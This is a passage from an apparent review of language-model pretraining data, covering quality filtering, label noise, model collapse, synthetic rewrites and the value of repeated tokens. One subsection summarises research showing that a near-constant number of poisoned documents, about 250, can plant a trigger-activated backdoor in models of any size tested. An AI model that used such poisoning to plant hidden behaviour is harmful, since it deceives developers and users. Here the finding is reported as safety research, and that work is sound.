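6 × 10⁻³ · C^0.14 for DCLM-RefinedWeb.

With ten times the compute, the best share grows by a factor of about 1.8 on one pool and 1.4 on the other. The difference becomes very large when the formulas are extrapolated.

| Pool | Best share at 10²⁰ operations | Best share at 10²³ operations | Compute at which the formula reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC | 4% | 22% | about 4 × 10²⁵ |
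| DCLM-RefinedWeb | 4% | 10% | about 10³⁰ |

The last column only illustrates how sensitive the result is to the exponent. Mizrahi and colleagues warn that the true curve may have a different shape near 100%. Here, 100% means all of DCLM-RefinedWeb, which had already passed several filters and contains only about a tenth of the tokens in the raw crawl.

With the model fixed at 6.6 billion parameters and only the training lengthened, the best share of Nemotron-CC to keep grew more slowly, with an exponent of 0.13. Much of the loosening of the best filter therefore seems to come from larger models rather than longer training, as the capacity explanation predicts.

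Nait Saada and colleagues ran a similar experiment and disagree. They used classifiers with several reference sets, and again avoided repetition. The best cut varied between settings, but they saw "no clear trend" after allowing for noise. They suspect that the trend Mizrahi and colleagues reported comes from extrapolation. This criticism is fair for part of the result, because the runs behind the fitted curves stopped at about 6 × 10²¹ operations, so the claim that the top 30% is best at 10²³ is a forecast.

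However, the two studies may conflict less than they seem to. The largest training run that Nait Saada and colleagues list, with 1.3 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, took about 10²¹ operations. Below that level, Mizrahi and colleagues also found that their strictest cut was usually best on Nemotron-CC. The two groups also ranked documents differently, and the best share to keep need not be the same for every ranking. The best filter probably does loosen eventually as training compute grows, but the rate is poorly known, so developers can't yet calculate the right cut with a formula.

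### How far away is the crossover?

To test whether their result would hold for the whole web, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison between unfiltered and RefinedWeb text with pools of up to 10 billion tokens. The amount of training needed before unfiltered text gave better results grew much faster than the pool. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion, so a pool 15 times as large took about 150 times as much training.

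Larger models needed fewer passes over the data before unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text, and smaller models sometimes never reached that point. At 80 million parameters, a model did better with unfiltered text on the smallest pool, but there was no sign that it ever would on the 10-billion-token pool. A model large enough to benefit from unfiltered text on one pool may therefore be too small to benefit on another.

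Mohri and colleagues then made two extrapolations of the trend to the full 240 trillion tokens. The first assumed 600 training tokens per parameter, the ratio for a recent DeepSeek model, and the second assumed four passes over the pool. Both put the crossover near 10³⁰ operations. By the usual formula for compute, the first implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters and about 40 passes over the pool, while the second implies about 170 trillion parameters.

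They estimate that the largest training runs so far used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so reaching the crossover would take roughly 2,000 times as much compute. They also cite a forecast of 10²⁹ operations by 2030, which would still be only a tenth of the amount needed. Filtering therefore remains the better choice for now for a developer who can use all of Common Crawl. It may not be for someone with a small fixed collection, such as a company's archive or the available text in a rare language, because compute may already be plentiful relative to the data.

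The estimate is very uncertain. The full pool is 24,000 times as large as the largest one tested, so a small error in the slope would change the answer by a large factor. The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both depend on the same measured crossing points. After very many passes, the loss also began to rise again despite tuning, so some crossings may never occur. The forecast also covers only RefinedWeb, and text from a looser or better filter could outperform unfiltered text for longer.

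### What the unfiltered result leaves out

Mohri and colleagues used only dense models, in which every parameter helps process every token. Many large models use a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks. According to *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), these models overfit more than dense ones when data is repeated. Since unfiltered text outperformed filtered text on the larger pools only after several passes, it might do so later or not at all with a mixture of experts. The paper also reports that dense models may deteriorate faster with repetition when at least half of their text is unfiltered, which would count against the idea that low-quality text doesn't harm them.

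The experiments also stopped at pretraining, so they do not show whether the advantage would remain after fine-tuning. They used only simple ordering and weighting of the data, although a developer could, for instance, train on everything first and finish with the best text. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from what the model learns from low-quality text and how much comes from regularisation. Mohri and colleagues note that synthetic text might work better if the benefit is mainly regularisation.

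Tolerance of junk does not protect a model from false statements. A fluent document that names Copenhagen as the capital of France is harder to recognise as bad data than shuffled words or random strings, and the researchers expect that enough such documents would teach a model the wrong answer. To look for such text, they had a language model judge web documents related to benchmark questions on religion, astronomy, biology and genetics. In each subject, documents that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least twelve to one, though most documents did neither.

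## Does a larger dataset dilute wrong or machine-generated examples?

A large enough dataset can compensate for random errors in its examples, because they partly cancel out. But if a fixed share of the data is wrong in the same way, the resulting error remains however large the dataset becomes. Text written by other models can contain both kinds of error.

### Random errors in labels

Suppose that every example belongs to one of two classes and that each label has a probability p of being wrong. Then n labels carry roughly as much information as

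n·(1 − 2p)²

correct ones. For example, 10,000 labels with an error rate of 20% are worth about 3,600 correct ones.

Suppose a feature of the input matches the true label 55% of the time and differs from it 45% of the time, a lead of 10 percentage points. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the feature matches only 53% of the recorded labels (0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2), so the lead shrinks to 6 points. A lead measured on n labels has a random error of about 1/√n, which is 1 point for 10,000 labels and 1.67 points for 3,600. The lead is therefore about six times the random error for both the 10,000 noisy labels and the 3,600 correct ones.

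| Wrong labels | What 10,000 labels are worth | Labels needed to match 10,000 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 6,400 | about 15,600 |
| 20% | 3,600 | about 27,800 |
| 40% | 400 | 250,000 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely for every example, and that each feature predicts the label only weakly. When the input fully determines the label, errors do more harm than the formula suggests. One correct label would then be enough to settle the class of a group of identical inputs, but a majority vote of five labels with 20% errors is still wrong 5.8% of the time, even though the formula treats those five as equivalent to 1.8 correct labels. A given network may also fail to use the information well. For example, a network that memorises every label, right or wrong, does not average the errors out.

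Random labels make a dataset less useful even when the number of correct labels stays the same. A dataset with n correct labels and α random ones for each correct one is about as useful as n/(1 + α) correct labels alone. For example, 1,000 correct labels mixed with 10,000 random ones are about as useful as 91 correct labels, so discarding the random labels would help if they could be identified.

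### Training on mostly random labels

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained image networks on a fixed number of correctly labelled images plus increasing numbers of randomly labelled ones. With 100 random labels for each correct one, their best network still classified 91% of MNIST digits correctly. About 11 of every 101 training labels were right, compared with 10.1 if all had been random. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85% with 10 random labels per correct one. On ImageNet, with 5 per correct one, the right class was among the network's top five guesses 70% of the time.

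Accuracy still fell as the number of random labels rose. The simplest network reached only 40% accuracy on the hardest MNIST test, and larger networks generally did better. Rolnick and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each noise level, so adding noisy data without adjusting the learning rate might do more harm.

More correct labels made up for the noise. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. If accuracy depends on n/(1 + α), where n is the number of correct labels and α is the number of random labels per correct one, the second figure should be about 9,300. That is close, given that the formula assumes two classes and weak features, while MNIST has ten classes that are easy to tell apart.

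On CIFAR-10, randomly labelled images from a different collection did about half as much damage as randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images. Images of pure static did no damage, much like junk text that a language model can recognise. Concentrating the wrong labels on particular classes made little difference until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one.

Later theory supports the last result. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that some kinds of network approach the best possible accuracy as data grows. The proof assumes that label errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes and that the error rate is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. For ten classes the limit is 90%, at which the correct label is only as common as each wrong one.

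In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) found that label noise in a limited dataset increased the test error of even very large networks. But moderate noise hardly changed the features that large networks computed in their hidden layers. Most of the damage was in the final layer, which turns those features into a label. Retraining only that layer on a small, carefully labelled set might therefore undo much of it.

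### Errors that point the same way

Now suppose that someone averages n temperature readings with standard deviation s, and that a share q of the thermometers read b degrees too high. The expected squared error is

s²/n + (q·b)².

This is the earlier formula for two hospitals, with the second hospital's share fixed at q. The table uses s = 1 and b = 1.

| Readings (n) | Error if 1% are biased | Error if only one is biased |
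|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000101 | 0.000001 |
| Unlimited | 0.0001 | 0 |

A larger dataset dilutes a bias only if the new examples have less of it. More text from the same websites will usually contain about the same share of errors.

A fixed bias need not change a model's most probable answer, though. Suppose twelve documents answer a question correctly for every one that gives a particular wrong answer. A model that learns these proportions gives the right answer a probability of about 92%, however many documents it trains on. Its loss stays higher than necessary, but its most probable answer is correct. This is why concentrated wrong labels did so little damage in the experiments of Rolnick and colleagues, who measured accuracy, which depends only on the most probable answer.

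### A small number of harmful documents

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion of harmful examples into training data. One possible aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In earlier studies, researchers assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger datasets harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that larger datasets did not dilute poisoned documents. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and an attack needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents throughout. Anthropic, the AI developer that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, puts the number at 250. Fine-tuning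 showed the same pattern.

The poisoned share of the data fell sharply as the datasets grew, so averaging cannot explain this result. Adding ordinary documents does little to counteract the planted behaviour, probably because they rarely involve it. A false claim about a capital city is different because many other documents contradict it.

The study covered only simple backdoors with low-stakes effects, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Larger models or more complex behaviours might require a different number of bad documents. The result also concerns one planted behaviour, so it does not imply that 250 bad documents would noticeably reduce a model's general quality.

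### Models trained on their own output

As more of the web comes from language models, new models increasingly train on the output of older ones. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call the resulting decline model collapse. Over several generations, models can first lose rare content and later produce output that bears little resemblance to the original data, often with much less variety. The paper attributes this to finite samples, models that cannot represent the data exactly, and imperfect training.

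Finite sampling alone can make models trained on other models' output lose words. A word that makes up one in every 1,000 words has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000 words. A model that copies the word frequencies in that sample will never produce the missing word, so a successor trained only on its output cannot learn it. If each successor is trained this way on a sample of the same size, only one word eventually remains.

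Larger samples slow the buildup of error when each model trains on the previous model's output. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) gives a simple example in which each model estimates an average from data generated by the previous one. When the data have a variance of 1, a round with m samples adds 1/m to the expected squared error. If every round uses the same number of samples, the expected error after ten rounds is therefore ten times that after the first. If the number of samples doubles every round, the expected error never exceeds twice that after the first. In general, keeping the error bounded requires the sample size to grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds, and faster still if the estimates are biased. Even then, the extra synthetic data only preserves what the first model learned about the real world.

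Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned each new generation on text generated by the previous one. Later generations predicted real articles less well, though the decline was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. Later generations also produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, as well as some that it would almost never have produced.

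Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the models in the 2023 version of this experiment eventually stopped getting worse. Their perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose at first but then settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

### Replacing real data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that the damage stays limited when each generation trains on the original real data and all the synthetic data so far. They analysed a linear model that, in each round, generates new outputs for the same inputs, with fresh random noise. If the new data replace the old, the expected error after k rounds is k times that of the first. If the data accumulate, it is

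1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²

times the first-round error, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. When the data of round k arrive, they make up only 1/k of the dataset. Their noise therefore moves the model only 1/k as far, and its contribution to the squared error is 1/k² as large.

Dataset size is not the only reason. In the middle column below, the newest model generates an entirely new dataset each round, as large as the accumulated one would be, and the error still grows slowly without limit.

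| Round | Replace, same size | Replace, growing size | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.64 |

Small language models trained on TinyStories behaved similarly. Their test loss rose over the rounds when new data replaced old, though more slowly when the replacement sets grew. When new data was added to the old, the loss stayed level or fell. Larger datasets also meant more training steps, so the fall is not good evidence that the models learned anything from the synthetic stories. In an image model trained on photographs of faces, accumulating data slowed the deterioration but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

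In the linear model, every synthetic round makes the error slightly worse than it is after training once on the real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes the same point about accumulation more generally, citing work by Kazdan and colleagues.

On the web, models also train on one another's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network of models and data sources. In their theory, a model avoids collapse if everything it learns from can be traced back to a stable source, such as real data. A model with its own real data can still collapse if it also learns from a model that can't be traced back to a stable source.

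### Can 1% synthetic data stop progress?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, asked what happens when real and synthetic data grow together and the synthetic share stays fixed. For linear regression with d inputs and n examples, where n is much larger than d, they found that the error is approximately

σ²·d/n + q²·c².

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, q is the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the synthetic data depart from the true relationship. As in the thermometer example, more data shrinks the first term but not the second, so even a 1% synthetic share can eventually stop a larger dataset from helping.

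It can take a lot of data for the first term to fall to the level of the second. If σ and c are both 1, a 1% share adds an error of only 0.0001, and the first term does not fall that low until there are 10,000 examples per input. With a 10% share, it takes only 100 examples per input. Giving synthetic examples less weight helps, but in this theory their best weight approaches zero once real data is plentiful.

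Experiments partly support the claim that machine-generated examples can stop a network from improving as its dataset grows. Small networks trained on MNIST with machine-generated labels stopped improving unless the share of those labels was close to zero. GPT-2 models trained on simple stories improved more slowly when the data included synthetic text. Dohmatob and colleagues expected these models to plateau with still more data but did not observe it.

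Their result is compatible with that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because an error can stay below a limit and still stop falling. "Collapse" also means different things in the two papers.

| Study | Real data | Synthetic share | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Discarded, or 10% kept | All or most of the data | Rare content disappears and the output drifts from the original |
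| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | All kept | Rises every round | Error grows without limit |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | Grows with the dataset | Fixed | More data stops reducing the error |

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

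Schaeffer and colleagues consider accumulation the more realistic assumption, because existing internet data remains available after a model is trained. They conclude that a catastrophic decline is unlikely but that models will probably lose some rare content, with particular harm to minority groups. They do not know how much will disappear or how quickly. Their conclusion is partly a judgement about which experiments resemble real practice, and Schaeffer also co-wrote the paper on accumulation. But the concern about rare content is compatible with all three studies in the table, since average loss can change little even when a model gets much worse at rare material.

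### Synthetic text that helps

These theories mostly treat synthetic data as an inferior copy of real data. But developers often make synthetic data by having a capable model rewrite real documents. The rewritten text is based on a real source and can also contain information that the model learned from its own, much larger training set.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of synthetic text by training more than 1,000 language models. Training only on rewritten web pages was no better than training on unfiltered web text. A mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as web text 5 to 10 times faster when the data budget was large. Training only on textbook chapters that a model wrote from keywords alone was much worse than training on web text. A mixture with one-third textbook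 text beat web text only after about 20 billion tokens, and one with two-thirds did worse than web text.

Kang and colleagues take the results for rewritten text as evidence against the claim that any synthetic data eventually does harm. Their fitted curves also gave almost every mixture a lower irreducible loss than web text alone, but estimates of irreducible loss are very uncertain. The theory of strong collapse also assumes that the real training data match the test data. Kang and colleagues tested on Wikipedia and a varied collection of other text, so their web data was mismatched too. They studied only one round of synthetic training, with models of up to 3 billion parameters.

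Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, avoided that mismatch by testing on the same kind of web text they trained on. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of real text. Adding 32 rewrites of every document lowered the loss from 3.55 to 3.41, which they estimate would otherwise have taken 1.48 times as much real text. At an average of 708 tokens per rewrite, about 3.7 billion synthetic tokens therefore lowered the loss as much as about 96 million additional real ones would have. The gain levelled off near 32 rewrites. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised the figure to 1.64 times, and inserting machine-written explanations between its parts raised it to 1.80.

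More rewrites could hardly do harm in this experiment, because Kim and colleagues tuned the mixture and could always use less synthetic text. The rewrites came from a much stronger outside model, Llama 3.1 8B, so some of the benefit may be knowledge passed on from that model's training data. Kim and colleagues argue that this explains only part of the benefit, and they expect a model to benefit from its own rewrites too, given enough data and compute.

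The format of the rewritten text also matters. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) rewrote web pages in four teaching formats and trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. The table gives the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks. A model trained on DCLM, a filtered web dataset, scored 13.77.

| Format | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web text |
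|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

In their tests, any mix with 10% to 90% synthetic text did better than web text alone, and mixes with 60% to 80% did best. Kang and colleagues found that about 30% was usually best, but they measured loss on ordinary text instead of benchmark scores. The benchmarks may favour synthetic text because many of them use questions and answers, as do several of the synthetic formats. Scores improved most on reading comprehension and fell on everyday reasoning.

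Variety mattered more than a tidy format. In a sample of maths problems generated by Qwen 3 and SmolLM2, all of Qwen 3's outputs had the requested parts. Only 68% of SmolLM2's contained a complete solution, yet training on its text produced the better model. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to repetition in Qwen 3's text. In a larger sample, 76% of its outputs began with the same word. Similarly, random errors may average out across a dataset, but an error shared by every document cannot.

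Rewriting can also introduce false statements, and correctly formatted text can still contain wrong arithmetic. One safeguard is to discard wrong outputs before training. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes another, which is to train the generator itself. The generator receives a higher reward for text that is well written, faithful to the source document and useful for what the new model has yet to learn. Whenever the new model stops improving, the generator is trained again and produces new rewrites of the same real documents.

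## How much is a repeated example worth?

Machine rewriting lets a model train on the same document several times in different words, but repeating the original is simpler. Language model developers have more and more reason to repeat text, because compute is growing much faster than the stock of human text. A second pass over a dataset is worth almost as much as the same amount of new text. Later passes are worth less, and eventually another pass can make the model worse. How soon that happens depends mainly on the amount of unique text per parameter.

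### How much text is there?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A typical training set has 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to be using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if past trends continued.

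The estimate of 300 trillion tokens excludes private messages, images, video, synthetic text and text too poor to train on. It counts usable text more than once because models can reuse it. This multiplied the estimate by two to five, so it corresponds to roughly 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct text. In 2022, the same team had predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They revised that forecast partly because of new evidence on repetition and partly because carefully filtered web pages had proved at least as useful as books and scientific papers.

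For many languages and subjects, text is already scarce. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) note in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that filtering one large web collection leaves only about 100 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian.

### Counting a repeated token as a fraction of a new one

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 language models with up to 9 billion parameters, repeating the data to different degrees. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters for one pass over 178 billion tokens and another of the same size for four passes over 44 billion. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

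To summarise their results, they replaced the number of training tokens in the three-term loss formula with a smaller number, the effective data:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*)).

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeated tokens lose value. The best fit was R* ≈ 15, which makes each pass worth about 6% less than the one before. The table gives the results in multiples of U.

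| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent new tokens | Value of the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 16 | 10.5 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 40 | 14.9 | 0.08 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 16 | 0 |

Taken at face value, the formula implies that the newspaper network's 150 passes, about 20 billion tokens in all, are worth only about 2.1 billion new tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues treat model size similarly, with parameters beyond the number that suits the unique data counting for less and less.

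This formula cannot describe harm from repetition, because D′ grows with every pass and the predicted loss therefore always falls. Yet Muennighoff and colleagues saw loss rise in some runs, including models trained for 44 passes, and their formula greatly underestimated the final loss of those models. They deliberately left harm out because they expected suitable regularisation to prevent it. Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff's team also removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting the formula. The value of 15 therefore describes repetition that does not harm the model.

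### When another pass does harm

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) directly compared training on repeated text with training on new text. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters on web text for 1 to 16 passes, using 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter. For each run with repeated text, they worked out how much new text would have given the same loss in a single pass.

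From here on, R counts every pass, including the first. A run that makes R passes over U unique tokens processes D = R·U tokens in total. If it does as well as one pass over U′ new tokens, the average value of a repeated token is

(U′ − U)/(D − U).

For example, a model with about 59 million parameters made two passes over 25 billion tokens and reached the loss expected from 46.2 billion new ones. The second pass was therefore equivalent to 21.2 billion new tokens, so each repeated token was worth about 0.85 of a new one on average. This figure is imprecise because the learning curve is so flat at that point that a 0.2% change in the loss would put it anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12.

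In the main experiments, a token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one, depending on the length of training. By eight passes, the average value of a repeated token had fallen to about 0.65 in models trained on 300 tokens per parameter. In those trained on 5 tokens per parameter, it had fallen to zero or below. The average value reaches one half after approximately

2.7·(D/N)^0.24 passes,

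where N is the number of parameters. That is 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 passes at 300. The measured figures were 4.0 to 5.3 passes for budgets of up to 20 tokens per parameter, so the formula is slightly generous there.

In the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, the same halfway point comes at about 25 passes, whatever the budget. Some of the difference is in how the harm is classified, because their formula counts part of it as an effect of excess parameters instead of repeated tokens. Chai and Xiong also trained without weight decay, which makes overfitting more likely.

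Chai and Xiong then measured what repetition costs compared with training on the same number of new tokens. They give the loss in bits per byte, which averages over the bytes of the text instead of its tokens. The extra loss is approximately

0.02·z^1.07, where z = (R − 1)·N/U.

z is the number of extra passes divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. In this formula, the parameter count N includes the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary. If a model with 100 million parameters makes four passes over 2 billion tokens, z is 3 × 0.1/2 = 0.15, and repetition adds about 0.003 bits per byte to a loss of around 1. For a model with a billion parameters making the same four passes, z is 1.5, and repetition adds about 0.03 bits per byte.

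The penalty for repetition grows roughly in proportion to the number of extra passes, while the benefit of each pass shrinks, so the total loss eventually rises. Chai and Xiong could compare 80 of their repeated runs with a single pass over the same text. In 21 of them, nearly all with a high z, repetition led to a higher loss. A formula with an added penalty for repetition fitted all their runs to within about 3%, while an effective-data formula was off by about 13%.

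*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* supports this kind of formula with a separate set of experiments. Lovelace and colleagues trained models with 15 million to a billion parameters for up to 16 passes. Their simplest formula adds a penalty of P·(R − 1)·N/U, where P is a constant, to the usual three terms. It fitted their results much better than the effective-data formula did, and it also fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' published runs better.

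The size of the penalty depends on the training setup. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%. Chai and Xiong's constants come from models trained without weight decay, so they may overstate the harm to a well-regularised model.

### Do larger models tolerate fewer passes?

Some researchers found that repetition hurts larger models more than smaller ones, and others found that it hurts them slightly less. The formula for z explains most of this apparent conflict, because the effect of model size depends on what stays fixed as the model grows. Chai and Xiong tested three designs.

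| What stays fixed | What happens to z as the model grows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens (U) | Rises in proportion to model size | The best number of passes fell from 15.3 at 127 million parameters to 3.6 at 2 billion |
| Unique tokens per parameter (U/N) | Stays almost the same | The best number of passes stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters |
| Total tokens per parameter (D/N) | Stays almost the same | Repeating part of the data cost a third less at 1.2 billion parameters than at 45 million |

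These figures are for web text. In the third design, half of the training tokens came from a subset that the model saw eight times. Repetition did less harm in larger models partly because embeddings take up a smaller share of a large model, so z falls slightly with size even when the number of unique tokens per non-embedding parameter is constant.

In the earlier example, the penalty from repetition was about ten times as large for the billion-parameter model as for the smaller one because both had the same 2 billion unique tokens. With 20 billion unique tokens, the larger model would have the same z as the smaller one and about the same penalty.

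Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found the same reversal when they repeated only part of the training data, such as mathematical text, and filled the rest with new web pages. As the models grew, the best number of repeats fell towards one if the total number of training tokens stayed fixed, but rose slightly if the tokens increased in proportion to model size. A developer who uses small models to choose the number of repeats for a large one should therefore shrink the dataset in proportion to model size.

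### A larger model or more passes?

With a fixed amount of text, extra compute can go into a larger model or more passes over the text. Muennighoff and colleagues advised increasing both, with the number of passes growing slightly faster. Lovelace and colleagues' formula instead favours a larger model and fewer passes beyond a certain compute budget.

They tested this by using three formulas to choose a model size and number of passes, then training the models. The table gives the results for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. As with loss, lower perplexity is better.

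| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-term formula, counting repeats as new | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Effective data and effective parameters | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| With a penalty for repetition | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The penalty formula also gave the best model in the two other settings tested, though by a smaller margin. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old runs, because each formula was used to predict which new model would be best.

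Chai and Xiong's results seem to suggest the opposite. With 500 million unique tokens, their formula puts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, and using more compute in any way makes the model worse within the range they tested. But that range starts at 5 training tokens per parameter, and the 2.2-billion-parameter model above was trained on fewer than one. Chai and Xiong accept that much larger models might do better, and that strong weight decay could keep the loss falling as models grow. Near the best setting, the exact balance between model size and number of passes matters little. Counting repeated tokens as new when choosing that balance raised the predicted loss by at most 0.002 bits per byte.

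### Duplicates within the training set

A single pass over a dataset can still repeat examples, because the same text can appear on many web pages. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Models trained on such datasets copied more than 1% of their unprompted output word for word from the training data. Models trained on the deduplicated data produced memorised text a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach equal or better accuracy.

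Duplicates can also make a model look better than it is. More than 4% of the validation text in standard datasets overlapped with the training text, so a model could score well on that part from memory.

Repeating a small part of the data many times can harm a model even when most of the text is new. For *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues trained models on mixtures of new text and a repeated subset. When repeated text supplied 90% of the training tokens and appeared between 100 and 10,000 times, the test loss fell, rose and fell again during training. The loss peaked when the models began to memorise the repeated text, which suggests a form of double descent. When repeated text supplied 50% of the tokens, the loss instead stopped improving for a long stretch.

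An intermediate number of repeats did the most damage, probably because memorising the repeated text then took up the most capacity. Suppose 10 billion tokens of a 100-billion-token run come from a repeated subset. At two repeats, the subset has 5 billion distinct tokens, which are nearly as good as new text and hard to memorise. At 10,000 repeats, it has only a million, which a large model can memorise with a small part of its capacity. At 100 repeats, it has 100 million, which the model sees often enough to memorise but needs much more capacity to store. The shape of the curve alone does not prove this explanation.

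Chai and Xiong found that milder repetition did less harm. They trained models with 45 million parameters on mixtures in which part of the text appeared up to 32 times. None did better than a model trained on the same amount of entirely new text, but repetition did only about a quarter of the harm predicted by their formula for repeating the whole dataset.

The arrangement of the repeats matters too. When Chai and Xiong showed each portion of the data several times in a row, the loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when they spread the same repeats over separate passes. Changing the order of the portions within each pass made almost no difference. Repeating many documents once was also slightly better than repeating fewer documents several times.

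Removing every duplicate is not always best. FineWeb contains 15 trillion tokens of filtered English web text. According to Educating Silicon's *how much llm training data is there in the limit* (2024), removing all duplicates would leave only 3 to 4 trillion tokens, and the team that built FineWeb found that doing so made models worse. FineWeb has four or five copies of the average passage, far fewer than the sentence with 60,000 copies, and repetition at that level does little harm. The duplicates also give more weight to text that many sites have copied, which may be better than average.

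Deduplication is also hard to do completely. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, confirmed that models trained on deduplicated text memorise less. They suggest that some memorisation remains because a search through hundreds of gigabytes will miss some near-duplicates, and because there are several reasonable definitions of a duplicate. Two passages can also say the same thing in different words. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of redundancy. Li and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that it can also cause overfitting.

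### Mixing scarce text with plentiful text

Developers often have little text of the kind they most want and plenty of something else. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied this with more than 2,000 training runs. In one set, they limited German text to a fixed amount, repeated it as needed and filled the rest of the training budget with new English text. If German makes up a share h of the D training tokens and there are U unique German tokens, the model sees each one

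h·D/U

times. Too small a share teaches the model little German, and too large a share makes it overfit.

With 50 million German tokens available, the best share of German in the training data was 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million. Each model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so both shares amount to about 20 repeats of the German text. Across the experiments, the best number of repeats reached 15 to 20. Larger models overfitted sooner, but they reached a lower loss on German before that happened.

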